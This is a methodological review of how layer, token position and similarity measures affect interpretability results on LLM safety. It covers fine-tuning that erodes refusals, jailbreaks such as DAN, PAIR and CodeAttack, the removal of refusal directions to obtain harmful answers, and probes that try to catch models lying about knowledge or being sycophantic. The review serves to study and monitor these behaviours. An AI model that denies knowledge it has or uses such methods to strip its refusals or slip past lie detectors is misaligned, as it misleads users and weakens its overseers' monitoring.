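Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 reasoning examples that contained nothing harmful. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B version and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B version. To find the layers responsible, they measured drift, which is 1 − CKA between the model before and after training. They divided the drift on 300 harmful prompts by the drift on 300 harmless ones:

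$$r = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the layer changed more on harmful prompts.

| Model | Layer | Drift, harmful | Drift, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 3B | 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 3B | 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| 7B | 24 | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.70 |

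Layers 6 and 23 of the 3B model have almost the same ratio, but the drift at layer 6 is tiny. An extra 0.005 of drift on harmless prompts would lower the ratio to 1.5 at layer 6, but only to 2.1 at layer 23. Zhu and colleagues treat the high ratios in the early layers as noise and choose layers 20 to 26. Anyone using such a ratio should therefore report both drifts and set a minimum drift in advance.

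The study doesn't report chance scores, which could affect the ratio. By the formula for isotropic activations, drift is about $(1-b)(1-s)$, so a high chance score $b$ shrinks it. If $b$ is the same for both sets of prompts, it cancels out of the ratio. If it is 0.2 for harmful prompts and 0.5 for harmless ones, the ratio is 1.6 even when both sets have changed equally. Chance scores could differ in this way because harmless prompts on many subjects might well have a higher effective dimension than requests from ten categories of harm. Computing debiased CKA on the same activations would show whether this matters.

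The early drifts may also not be negligible. If the activations at layer 6 were isotropic, the measured drift of 0.024 would correspond to a true drift of 0.19. The activations at the last layer cannot be isotropic, because the measured drift there is 0.541 and even unrelated isotropic activations would have a drift of only 0.13. If the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer are at least as similar to its parent's as chance would produce, their effective dimension is at most about 140.

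Because each CKA covers only harmful or only harmless prompts, the ratio also does not capture any movement that all harmful prompts share. Zhu and colleagues measured this movement separately, along a direction from compliance to refusal. In the 7B model, harmful prompts moved away from refusal by an average of 7.1 in layers 15 to 19, where the ratio is high, and by 15.1 in layers 20 to 23, where it is mostly below 1. These distances are hard to compare because activations can grow with depth, but the layers with the highest ratios are not those with the largest movement.

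The best evidence for the ratio comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but penalized movement along the refusal direction in chosen layers only.

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% |
| 3B | None | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% |
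| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% |

In the 7B model, penalizing the layers with the highest ratios worked well, and adding layers with ratios below 1 made the result worse. In the 3B model, penalizing the seven layers first chosen barely helped. Penalizing only two of them reduced harmful answers more, but accuracy on a test of safety knowledge then fell from 57.9% to 46.0%. The ratio was therefore a useful starting point for one of two models, with one random seed. The same kind of training did not make Qwen2.5-14B less safe, so its ratios would be a good control. If they also peak well above 1, a high ratio does not indicate a loss of safety.

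### How much a system prompt changes

Usama and Chang gave 17 models the same 100 queries with and without each of 20 system prompts. They computed CKA over the tokens of each query, averaged it over the queries, and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, and safety prompts changed 7.3%. They conclude that models process safety instructions without being deeply affected by them, and offer this as an explanation of why jailbreaks succeed.

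To justify the cut-off, they report that activations under identical prompts have an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This puts the cut-off about 16 standard deviations below the average, not 300 as they state. These figures also cover only unchanged activations. For unrelated isotropic activations with 4,096 entries, CKA stays above the cut-off of 0.95 unless the query has more than about 216 tokens, so on shorter queries the method would count unrelated sets as unchanged. Real activations have a lower chance score, since many layers did fall below the cut-off, but we can't tell how much lower without shuffled scores.

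The chance score is unlikely to explain the difference between persona and safety prompts, because both use the same models and queries, but it does make the percentages hard to interpret. The cut-off does too, because Usama and Chang prove that for small changes, drift grows with the square of the change. A prompt with a drift of 0.01 may change the activations a third as much as one with a drift of 0.09, yet the cut-off counts the first as no change.

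A bigger problem is that the 100 queries are general ones about facts, reasoning and writing. An instruction to refuse harmful requests should have little effect on how a model processes such queries, so we would expect only a small change even from a safety prompt that works well. The study's causal test does not address this problem, because it uses coding tasks and measures how much of each answer is code. Repeating the CKA comparison on harmful requests would test the conclusion about jailbreaks much better.

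Usama and Chang also compared safety prompts with one that tells the model it has no restrictions. The layer-by-layer CKA scores of the two had an average correlation of 0.997, and they infer from this that both use the same internal pathways. But CKA does not measure the direction of a change. Two prompts could have the same CKA with the model without a system prompt even if one moved activations towards refusal and the other moved them away from it. If a prompt added the refusal direction equally to every token, CKA would not fall at all.

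### Similar activations, different answers

For the reasoning study, Usama and Chang gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared all 91 pairs. Average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. In the middle layers, average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. High CKA with a well-behaved model is therefore weak evidence that another model will behave the same way.

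The claim that models are more alike on hard problems is less secure. With all subjects together, CKA was 0.067 higher on hard problems than on easy ones. The number of problems explains only part of this gap, because for isotropic activations of any width, going from 224 to 201 inputs raises the chance score by at most 0.027. The mix of subjects may matter more. Within subjects, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for truthfulness, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics, an average of 0.02. The comparison by answers has a similar weakness, since the number of problems differs from pair to pair and a smaller set has a higher chance score.

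Another result suggests that the small sets inflate CKA. On all 800 problems together, trained models averaged a CKA of 0.612, far below the scores for either the hard or the easy problems and below the 0.864 of untrained models. A different choice of layers could have contributed to this gap.

A score of 0 can mislead too. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. But if every prompt ends with the same token, as it does with most chat templates, there is a simpler explanation. The last token then has the same starting vector for every prompt, so centering turns all of these vectors into zeros. CKA becomes 0 divided by 0, which software may report as 0.

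They also split each model's layers at the point where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct. Average CKA is 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which they take as evidence that models encode problems similarly but work out answers differently. But when they group layers by depth alone, CKA in the deep layers is 0.917, so late layers cannot have low CKA in general. The 0.274 may instead depend on where the probe splits each model and which layers are then paired for comparison.

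## Which layer is read

In a common picture of language models, early layers mostly carry the wording of the text, middle layers carry more abstract properties such as harmfulness, and late layers prepare the next token. The network's design makes this plausible. The residual stream starts as a separate lookup for each token, so a property that depends on several words together takes a few layers to appear. After the last layer, the model computes next-token probabilities from the vector.

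*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to tell the models' deceptive arguments from their honest ones. The probes' accuracy was near 50% in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers and fell slightly towards the end. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-8B's output matrix to turn intermediate activations into words. Harmless requests produced words such as "sure" and "glad", while harmful ones produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately".

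But the stages overlap a great deal. Zhang and colleagues could also separate harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy at many layers. This accuracy can have different causes at different depths. Their two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so differences in wording may have been enough to separate them in the early layers. In a late layer, a probe for harmful requests may be detecting the upcoming refusal.

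### Layers 20 and 40 of Llama-3.3-70B

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detectors on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the tested models wrote themselves. Its hardest dataset, HP-KR, has 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies in which the model reports whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. In nearly all of the lies, the model denies knowing an answer it knows.

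They trained their baseline probe on statements made under instructions to be honest or to deceive. They compared it with mean-difference directions from role-play, in which the model answers questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. The published version of this persona direction uses eight deceptive and seven honest roles. An extended version adds ten roles, four of which deny knowing things they know. The table gives the AUROC on HP-KR.

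| Detector | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probe | 0.109 | 0.936 | 0.828 |
| Published persona direction | 0.148 | 0.593 | 0.589 |
| Extended persona direction | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.894 |

At layer 20 the probe separates the two groups well, but with the wrong sign. It ranks an honest reply above a lie 89% of the time, so reversing the sign would give an AUROC of 0.891. A user would need labelled lies of this kind to know that the sign should be reversed.

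The wording of the replies probably explains most of the reversal. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that only checked whether a reply was a denial would catch 89.9% of the lies and flag 6.8% of the honest replies. For such a yes-or-no detector,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.899 - 0.068}{2} \approx 0.916$$

With the sign reversed, it would score 0.084. The probe scores close to these two values at layers 40 and 20, which would be expected if its direction pointed towards denials at layer 40 and away from them at layer 20.

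Layer 40 is not better for every kind of lie. On a dataset about insider trading, the layer-40 probe scored only 0.338, while the benchmark's own probe, trained by the same recipe at layer 20, scored 0.93. Moving to layer 40 reversed the probe's sign on this dataset, although it corrected the sign on another.

Detection at a threshold can depend on the layer even when AUROC barely changes between layers. A persona direction built from the ten new roles alone had AUROCs of 0.890, 0.919 and 0.908 at layers 20, 40 and 44. Al Zami and colleagues also tested it with a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was then 0.533, 0.910 and 0.757 at the same three layers. The baseline probe caught none of the 139 lies at that threshold, even at layer 40.

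### What random directions score

As a baseline for these AUROCs, Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions of length 1, scored the same replies along each direction at the same layer, and computed an AUROC for each. The middle 95% of these AUROCs form the random band. For HP-KR at layer 40, the band's upper edge is 0.926. Reversing a direction changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$, and a random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the lower edge should be about 0.074.

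Random directions can score this high because lies and honest replies differ so much in wording. If denials differ from other replies in many entries of the activation, almost any direction will separate them to some extent, and about half of these directions will have the right sign.

The published persona direction's 0.593 at layer 40 is well inside the band, and so is the extended direction's 0.912, which looked like a strong result. The probe's 0.936 is only 0.010 above the upper edge, and drawing new random directions moves that edge by up to about 0.01. Al Zami and colleagues do not give a band for the whole of HP-KR at layer 20. If it is as wide there as at layer 40, the scores of 0.109 and 0.148 are also inside it, and a direction unrelated to lying could easily show the same reversal.

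A direction that scores inside the band may still be useful. The extended direction averaged 0.899 over five datasets, while 97.5% of comparable directions built from randomly chosen personas averaged less than 0.814. But its score on HP-KR alone is not enough to show that it detects lying.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues also compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On this subset, they tested a further direction, called the knowledge direction. It is the average activation for questions the model can answer minus the average for questions nobody can answer, with the same scripted denials after both.

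| Layer | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of random band |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.531 | 0.626 |
| 24 | 0.652 | 0.649 |
| 28 | 0.722 | 0.662 |
| 32 | 0.783 | 0.702 |
| 40 | 0.793 | 0.734 |
| 60 | 0.793 | 0.742 |
| 79 (last) | 0.823 | 0.760 |

The band is wider in later layers, so an AUROC of 0.70 would be above it at layer 28 but inside it at layer 40. Comparing raw scores between layers is therefore misleading unless each score is judged against its own layer's band. At layer 40, the published and extended persona directions scored 0.715 and 0.721 on these replies, both inside the band. The baseline probe scored 0.779.

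The knowledge direction's signal appears between layers 20 and 32, which fits the first part of the three-stage picture, but its score is highest at the final layer, which does not fit the last part. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so the direction may be detecting a difference between the questions instead of the model's knowledge.

### How researchers choose a layer

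Many researchers fix the layer by hand or by convention, as Huang and colleagues did with their refusal windows. Liars' Bench uses layer 20 for Llama. Al Zami and colleagues chose the middle layer in advance, following earlier work, and labeled layers 36 and 44 as chosen after seeing results. Others train a probe at every layer and keep the layer whose probe has the best validation score.

Arditi and colleagues chose a direction, and therefore a layer, by its effect on the model's behaviour. They removed each candidate direction while the model processed 32 harmful validation requests, and measured the probability that its reply would begin with a typical refusal token, such as "I". They selected the direction whose removal lowered this probability most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it left predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.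 They excluded the last 20% of layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing "I". This method finds a layer from which a direction can control refusal, which need not be the layer where a probe detects harmfulness best.

*COSMIC* replaces the refusal tokens with cosine similarity. It first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations. It then adds each candidate direction to the activations of harmless prompts and measures how similar the result is to the activations of ordinary harmful prompts at those layers. It also removes the direction from harmful prompts and compares them with ordinary harmless ones. It selects the direction with the highest sum of the two cosines. It still uses the model's outputs to reject directions whose removal changes the output probabilities on harmless prompts too much.

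For all seven models in which the method of Arditi and colleagues found a direction, *COSMIC* chose the same layer or an adjacent one, but it chose the same token position for only four. The method of Arditi and colleagues found no suitable direction for Gemma-2-27B. *COSMIC* chose layer 0 for that model, and removing the direction had no effect on refusals (ASR 0.00). The *COSMIC* search always selects the candidate with the highest cosine, even when no candidate works. With a different formula for adding and removing directions, the same search chose layer 21 and the ASR was 0.53.

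Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high for late layers, because a change made so close to the output can alter the late activations that the method compares without changing whether the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-70B, similarity peaked between layers 25 and 35 at four of the five token positions, but at the last token it rose sharply after layer 35. *COSMIC* therefore discards last-token directions from layers beyond the typical peak of the other positions.

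### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Suppose a researcher computes the test AUROC at every layer and reports the highest. Each measured value is the layer's true AUROC plus an error that depends on which prompts are in the test set. The highest value tends to come from a layer with a lucky error. If the true AUROC is $a$ at every layer and the errors are $e_\ell$, the expected result is

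$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\ell\,(a + e_\ell)\right] = a + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\ell e_\ell\right]$$

and the last term is positive even though each error averages zero.

Reporting only the best-scoring layer tends to overstate a detector's AUROC, and the 190 identical replies allow a rough estimate of by how much. The 95% interval for the knowledge direction at layer 40 runs from 0.728 to 0.852, so the standard error is about 0.03. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.70 at all 16 layers that Al Zami and colleagues tested. If the errors were independent across layers, its best layer would score $0.70 + 1.77 \times 0.03 \approx 0.753$ on average. However, the errors are correlated because every layer processes the same replies. If the correlation were 0.8, the excess would shrink from 0.053 to about 0.024.

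A search over layers also finds layers where a direction happens to line up with a dataset's wording, and the random band shows how large that effect can be. In Qwen2.5-72B, Al Zami and colleagues fitted the sign of the extended persona direction on one dataset, tested it on the others, and averaged over all such pairs. The average AUROC was 0.453 at the middle layer and 0.852 at a much later layer that they identified only after seeing the results. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap. Only new data can show whether the later layer detects lies in general or just suits these datasets.

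Nested selection avoids the inflation by choosing the layer without the test data. The researcher sets the test data aside and splits the rest into training and validation data. After training a probe at every layer, the researcher picks the layer with the best validation score and computes the test score for that layer only. With cross-validation, the researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, in every fold. The test errors don't affect which layer is chosen, so the expected test score in the example above is 0.70. The chosen layer's validation score is still inflated, so the test score is the one to report.

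Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, selected layers in this way for probes that detect harmful prompts, using nine models and seven benchmarks. The chosen layer averaged an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.933 for the last layer. On the three hardest benchmarks, the chosen layer scored lower than the last layer in two of the nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B (0.875 versus 0.888). Choosing the layer by its test score could not have produced this result, because the highest score across all layers is never below the last layer's.

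Nested selection does not help if the validation data differ from the data to which the claim applies. For example, validation on HP-KR would favour layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B over layer 20, but validation on insider trading would favour layer 20. After a search over layers, the random band should also be adjusted by putting each random direction through the same search, as in the correction for the highest CKA over layer pairs.

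### Using many layers at once

Combining layers seems to make choosing one unnecessary. Sim and Park took the activation of the last prompt token at every layer and scored it in three ways, using its distances to the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts, its nearest neighbours, and a linear probe. Their method, Geometry-Lite, uses 39 numbers to summarize how these scores change across layers and feeds those numbers to a logistic regression. They compared it with simply stacking one score per layer, from either a linear probe or a mean-difference direction.

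| Method | AUROC, benchmarks seen in training | Harmful prompts caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| Stacked linear probes | 0.954 | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Stacked mean-difference scores | 0.911 | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% | 0.898 |

Using many layers helped, especially at a strict threshold and on benchmarks held out of training, but the gain depended on how each layer was read. Stacked mean-difference scores did worse than a single layer on benchmarks used in training and much better on held-out ones. On ToxicChat, a held-out set of real user prompts, they reached 0.877, compared with 0.799 for stacked linear probes and 0.751 for the single layer. On BeaverTails, another held-out set, no method scored above 0.767.

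Sim and Park traced this difference to the linear probes. On the training benchmarks, the probes separated safe from unsafe prompts about 2.6 times as strongly as the mean-difference directions did. On a held-out benchmark, the probes kept 43% of that separation on average, while the mean-difference directions kept all of it. Stacking more layers does not correct a probe that has learned features specific to its training data.

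Averaging scores across layers gives some protection against a bad choice of layer. Al Zami and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over 16 layers and got better results than from a layer picked at random. However, averaging did worse than layer 40 alone for every direction not trained on lies. Only the baseline probe improved, from 0.778 to 0.807 on average over five datasets.

### Matching layers between models

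Layer 20 is a quarter of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but halfway through Mistral-Small, which has 40 layers. Researchers often compare models by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. This assumes that models reach the same stages of processing at the same relative depth.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that layers at the same relative depth play the same role in different models. If we insert 20 layers at the start of an 80-layer model, and those layers add zero to the residual stream, the model computes exactly what it did before. But the old layer 20 is now layer 40 of 100, so its relative depth has gone from 25% to 40%.

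The best layer also varies between real models. Arditi and colleagues studied three models with 80 layers, and their best refusal direction came from layer 21 in Llama-2 70B, layer 25 in Llama-3 70B and layer 62 in Qwen 72B. Even within the Llama-2 family, the best layer was 44% of the way through the 7B model, 65% through the 13B and 26% through the 70B. These figures may exaggerate the differences, since several layers can work almost equally well and the method selects only the best one.

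A small change in layer can matter a lot in one model and hardly at all in another. Al Zami and colleagues tested the extended persona direction at the middle layer and at layers about 5% of the depth before and after it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average AUROCs across datasets, again with the sign fitted on one dataset at a time, were 0.927 at the earlier layer, 0.916 at the middle layer and 0.903 at the later layer. In Gemma-3-27B, they were 0.425, 0.921 and 0.832, in the same order. Someone who read Gemma three layers before the middle would have concluded that the direction fails in that model.

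One alternative is to match layers by what they do. To find counterparts of Llama's layer 20, Al Zami and colleagues looked for the layer in Mistral and Gemma where their baseline probe reproduced the benchmark's published results. They chose layer 9 of 40 in Mistral (23% depth) and layer 8 of 62 in Gemma (13%). This method is circular if the researcher then compares the models on the same results. Researchers can avoid this by applying one selection rule to the same validation prompts in every model and using other prompts for the final comparison.

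### Layer dependence as a finding about the model

One could object that differences in scores between layers are not a defect of the measure. If a property is present at layer 40 and absent at layer 20, a good measure should give different scores, just as a thermometer should give different readings at different depths of a lake.

The knowledge direction's rise between layers 20 and 32 is informative because each layer has its own random band and the wording of the replies is fixed. A second direction, built from new questions, gave almost the same curve, with 0.520 at layer 20 and 0.779 at layer 32, so the curve does not depend on the particular questions used to build the direction. However, both directions were scored on the same 190 replies.

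The objection is weaker for the baseline probe. Training at another layer also produces another direction, so the change from 0.109 to 0.936 combines the effect of the layer with the effect of what the probe happened to learn there. In the benchmark's paper, a probe trained at layer 20 on examples from HP-KR itself reached an AUROC of 0.97. Layer 20 therefore does contain information that separates these lies from honest replies, even if much of it concerns wording. The low score shows that a direction learned from other data does not transfer to HP-KR at that layer. It does not show that the model represents lying only in later layers.

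## Which token is read

Even at the same layer, activations a few tokens apart can carry different safety-relevant properties.

### Positions in a sample prompt

When a user asks Llama 3 "How do I pick a lock?", the template adds five tokens between the question mark and the model's answer.

| Position | Token | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Question mark at the end of the request | Signs of harmfulness |
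| −5 | End-of-turn marker | Refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues for Llama-3 8B |
| −4 to −2 | Header that names the assistant as the next speaker | Further candidates for a refusal direction |
| −1 | Blank line, the last token of the whole prompt | Default in many studies |
| After the prompt | Words of the answer | Signs of deception or of harmful content |

Researchers can also average representations over the request, the answer or all tokens. Attention lets all six prompt positions in the table draw on the whole request, so the representation at any of them could carry any property of the request. But only at −6 does the token itself vary with the request. Without the question mark, that token would be "lock" or a piece of that word.

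The last token of the prompt is still a common choice. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, computes refusal directions at that position from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, all with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

A mean difference between harmful and harmless requests can mix harmfulness with refusal, as the reference directions behind RAS can. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two properties using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

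Deleting the template tokens that follow a harmful request makes a model much less likely to refuse it, which suggested that refusal forms partly at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

At each position, they computed one centre for the harmful requests that the model refused and another for the harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which centre was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless requests that it refused. None of these requests used a jailbreak.

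| Request | Closer centre at the end of the request | Closer centre at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the template they group by what the model is about to do.

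The harmless requests that the model refused are evidence that the first grouping reflects more than alarming words, a possible confound because the last request token varies. These requests were closer to the harmless centre, even though models often refuse such requests because of their wording (a question about killing a computer process, for example).

Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens. Only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of misbehaving request by harmfulness in every model. In Llama 3's template this token is right next to position −5, so an error of one position could change which property a study measures.

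### Steering with each direction

The study acknowledges another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the template. A model might answer a harmful request because it misjudged the request as harmless, in which case activations at the last token would still group by harmfulness as the model judges it.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The cosine between them is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the two directions cannot be distinguished by refusals alone.

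They therefore changed the prompt to describe what the user wanted, such as making a cake, and ask whether this could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. It normally replied "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

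This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a common way to refuse. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request also produced "No", which suggests that the direction makes negative words more likely regardless of the request. If so, the "No" for the cake does not show that the model's judgement stayed the same. In reply to a reader, Zhao and colleagues said that without the two fixed answers they would expect a mix of replies that decline to answer and replies that resemble "No". Repeating the test with neutral answer words, such as two colours, would be more informative.

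### How two studies can disagree about one model

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This reversed the models' behaviour but had little effect on the harmfulness signal at the end of the request.

Two studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions because they read different tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's attack success rate (ASR) from 5% to 90%. One team trains a probe on the last token of the request, finds that it still separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and reports that the model's safety representations survived. Another team projects the last template token onto the refusal direction, finds that harmful requests now score like harmless ones, and reports that safety has collapsed. Both measurements can be correct. The first tests whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, while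 the second tests whether it is about to refuse them, so only the second would have indicated the rise in ASR.

The harmfulness signal is still useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which centre it is closer to. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. But the detector protects users only if an operator acts on its warnings, since the model may still answer.

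### Reading the answer

Some attacks hide the harm in the request so well that a prompt-side measurement misses it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for signs of harmfulness and refusal in the answer instead, averaging the activations over its first 32 tokens. They needed three kinds of answer: ordinary answers to harmless requests, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers. Since the models normally refuse, they obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction during generation. The two answer-side directions, before scaling to length 1, are

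$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

They then examined successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 27.

| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (asks the model to play an unrestricted character) | High | Low | Both high |
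| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | Below zero | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | Low | Low | Both moderate |

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful. There are two reasons for caution. First, they scored each type of prompt at the answer token where its signal was strongest, which can inflate a score just as reporting the best layer can. Second, answer activations reflect words the model has already written, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless answers may partly detect vocabulary.

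The PAIR result also limits what one can infer from a reading at the end of the template, because the model complied with those prompts even though they scored high on refusal.

The formulas show a further problem. In Llama, the cosine between the two answer-side directions is 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. A positive cosine means that

$$(\bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}})\cdot v_{\text{harm}} > 0$$

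so refusals score higher on average along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the cosine is 0.69 at layer 27, so the effect is stronger. Someone who used this direction to flag harmful answers would flag the refusals first.

In some models, a direction taken from the prompt is also a poor substitute for one taken from the answer. In Qwen, the cosine between the prompt and answer versions of the refusal direction is 0.10 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 27. For the harmfulness direction, it is 0.19 and 0.31 at the same layers, so even the closest pair is about 72 degrees apart. The two versions are more similar in Llama.

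Training can also change what a token position encodes. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned both models so that harmful requests would activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, in the prompt and in the answer. The average attack success rate over four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen. In the trained layers, the harmfulness direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the template became much more similar, so measurements at the two positions, which had been largely separate, now overlapped.

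### Positions in a text and the position before the answer

A study outside safety found a similar contrast between the text a model processes and the point where it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions (base models trained further to become assistants) whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes for the same distinction, on the average activation over the text and on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

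The study measures performance by $d'$, which is 0 at chance and is related to AUROC by

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92.

Laubrock trained a probe on the base model and tested it on the post-trained one, then did the reverse. The loss is the drop in $d'$ compared with a probe trained and tested on the same model. For probes on the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. For probes at the last token, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. If a probe starts at a $d'$ of 2, a loss of 0.15 lowers its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a loss of 1.3 lowers it to 0.69.

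Many of the text probes were at the highest $d'$ the data allow, so a small loss would not show. The short chat messages are the best test because their probes were below this limit, and the largest loss there was only 0.16.

At the last token, even probes trained and tested on the same model did worse after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts. The largest drop in $d'$ was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries. In these families, post-training seems to have reduced the information that a linear probe can read just before the answer, rather than only moving it to another direction. OLMo 2 showed no such decline, and the results for Apertus were mixed.

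Laubrock also tested which positions affect the answers by copying activations between versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, the AUROC of the Apertus base model's answers was about 0.62, and it fell to 0.49 after the first stage of post-training. At layer 16, copying the base model's activations for the text into the post-trained model did not raise it (0.47), but copying those for the question that followed the text restored it to 0.61. In lower layers, the activations for the text also contributed to the difference.

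The prompt in these experiments ended with the German for "Answer:" and had no chat template, so the contrast between positions does not depend on special template tokens. Harmfulness and refusal may not behave in the same way, although the fine-tuning result of Zhao and colleagues suggests that they do. Measuring only at the text tokens could easily miss what post-training changed, while measuring only at the last token could overstate how much the model has lost.

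### One token, an average or learned weights

Bajwa and Poesio compared three ways of getting one score for a passage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first uses only the last token, and the second averages the probe's scores over all selected tokens. The third, attention pooling, learns a weight for each token together with the classifier. The table gives AUROCs on new kinds of data.

| Method | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
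|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | **0.879** |
| Mean difference, average | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | **0.722** | **0.774** | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The best method depends on where in the text the evidence appears. Whether a situation is high-stakes can depend on details throughout a conversation, which favours averaging over tokens. The sycophantic and candid replies in this dataset follow a template and usually differ only in the last content word, which either repeats the user's error or corrects it.

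Suppose a reply has 12 tokens, and each token's score has independent noise with standard deviation 1. If sycophancy raises only the last token's score, by 3, the signal-to-noise ratio at that token is 3. Averaging over all 12 tokens reduces the signal to $3/12 = 0.25$ and the noise to $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, so the ratio falls to 0.87. If sycophancy instead raises every token's score by 1, the ratio is 1 at the last token and about 3.5 for the average. Real token scores are correlated, so averaging usually helps less than this.

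Attention pooling was never the best method on new data, but it was always within 0.04 of the best, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows in advance where the evidence will be. In one sycophantic reply, it gave 38% of its weight to the word that repeated the user's claim.

Differences can be larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, the mean-difference probe for sycophancy caught 20.0% of cases when it used the last token and 1.8% when it averaged over tokens.

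The comparison is slightly biased towards averaging, because Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer by how well an averaged mean-difference probe performed. The last-token probes might have done better at other layers.

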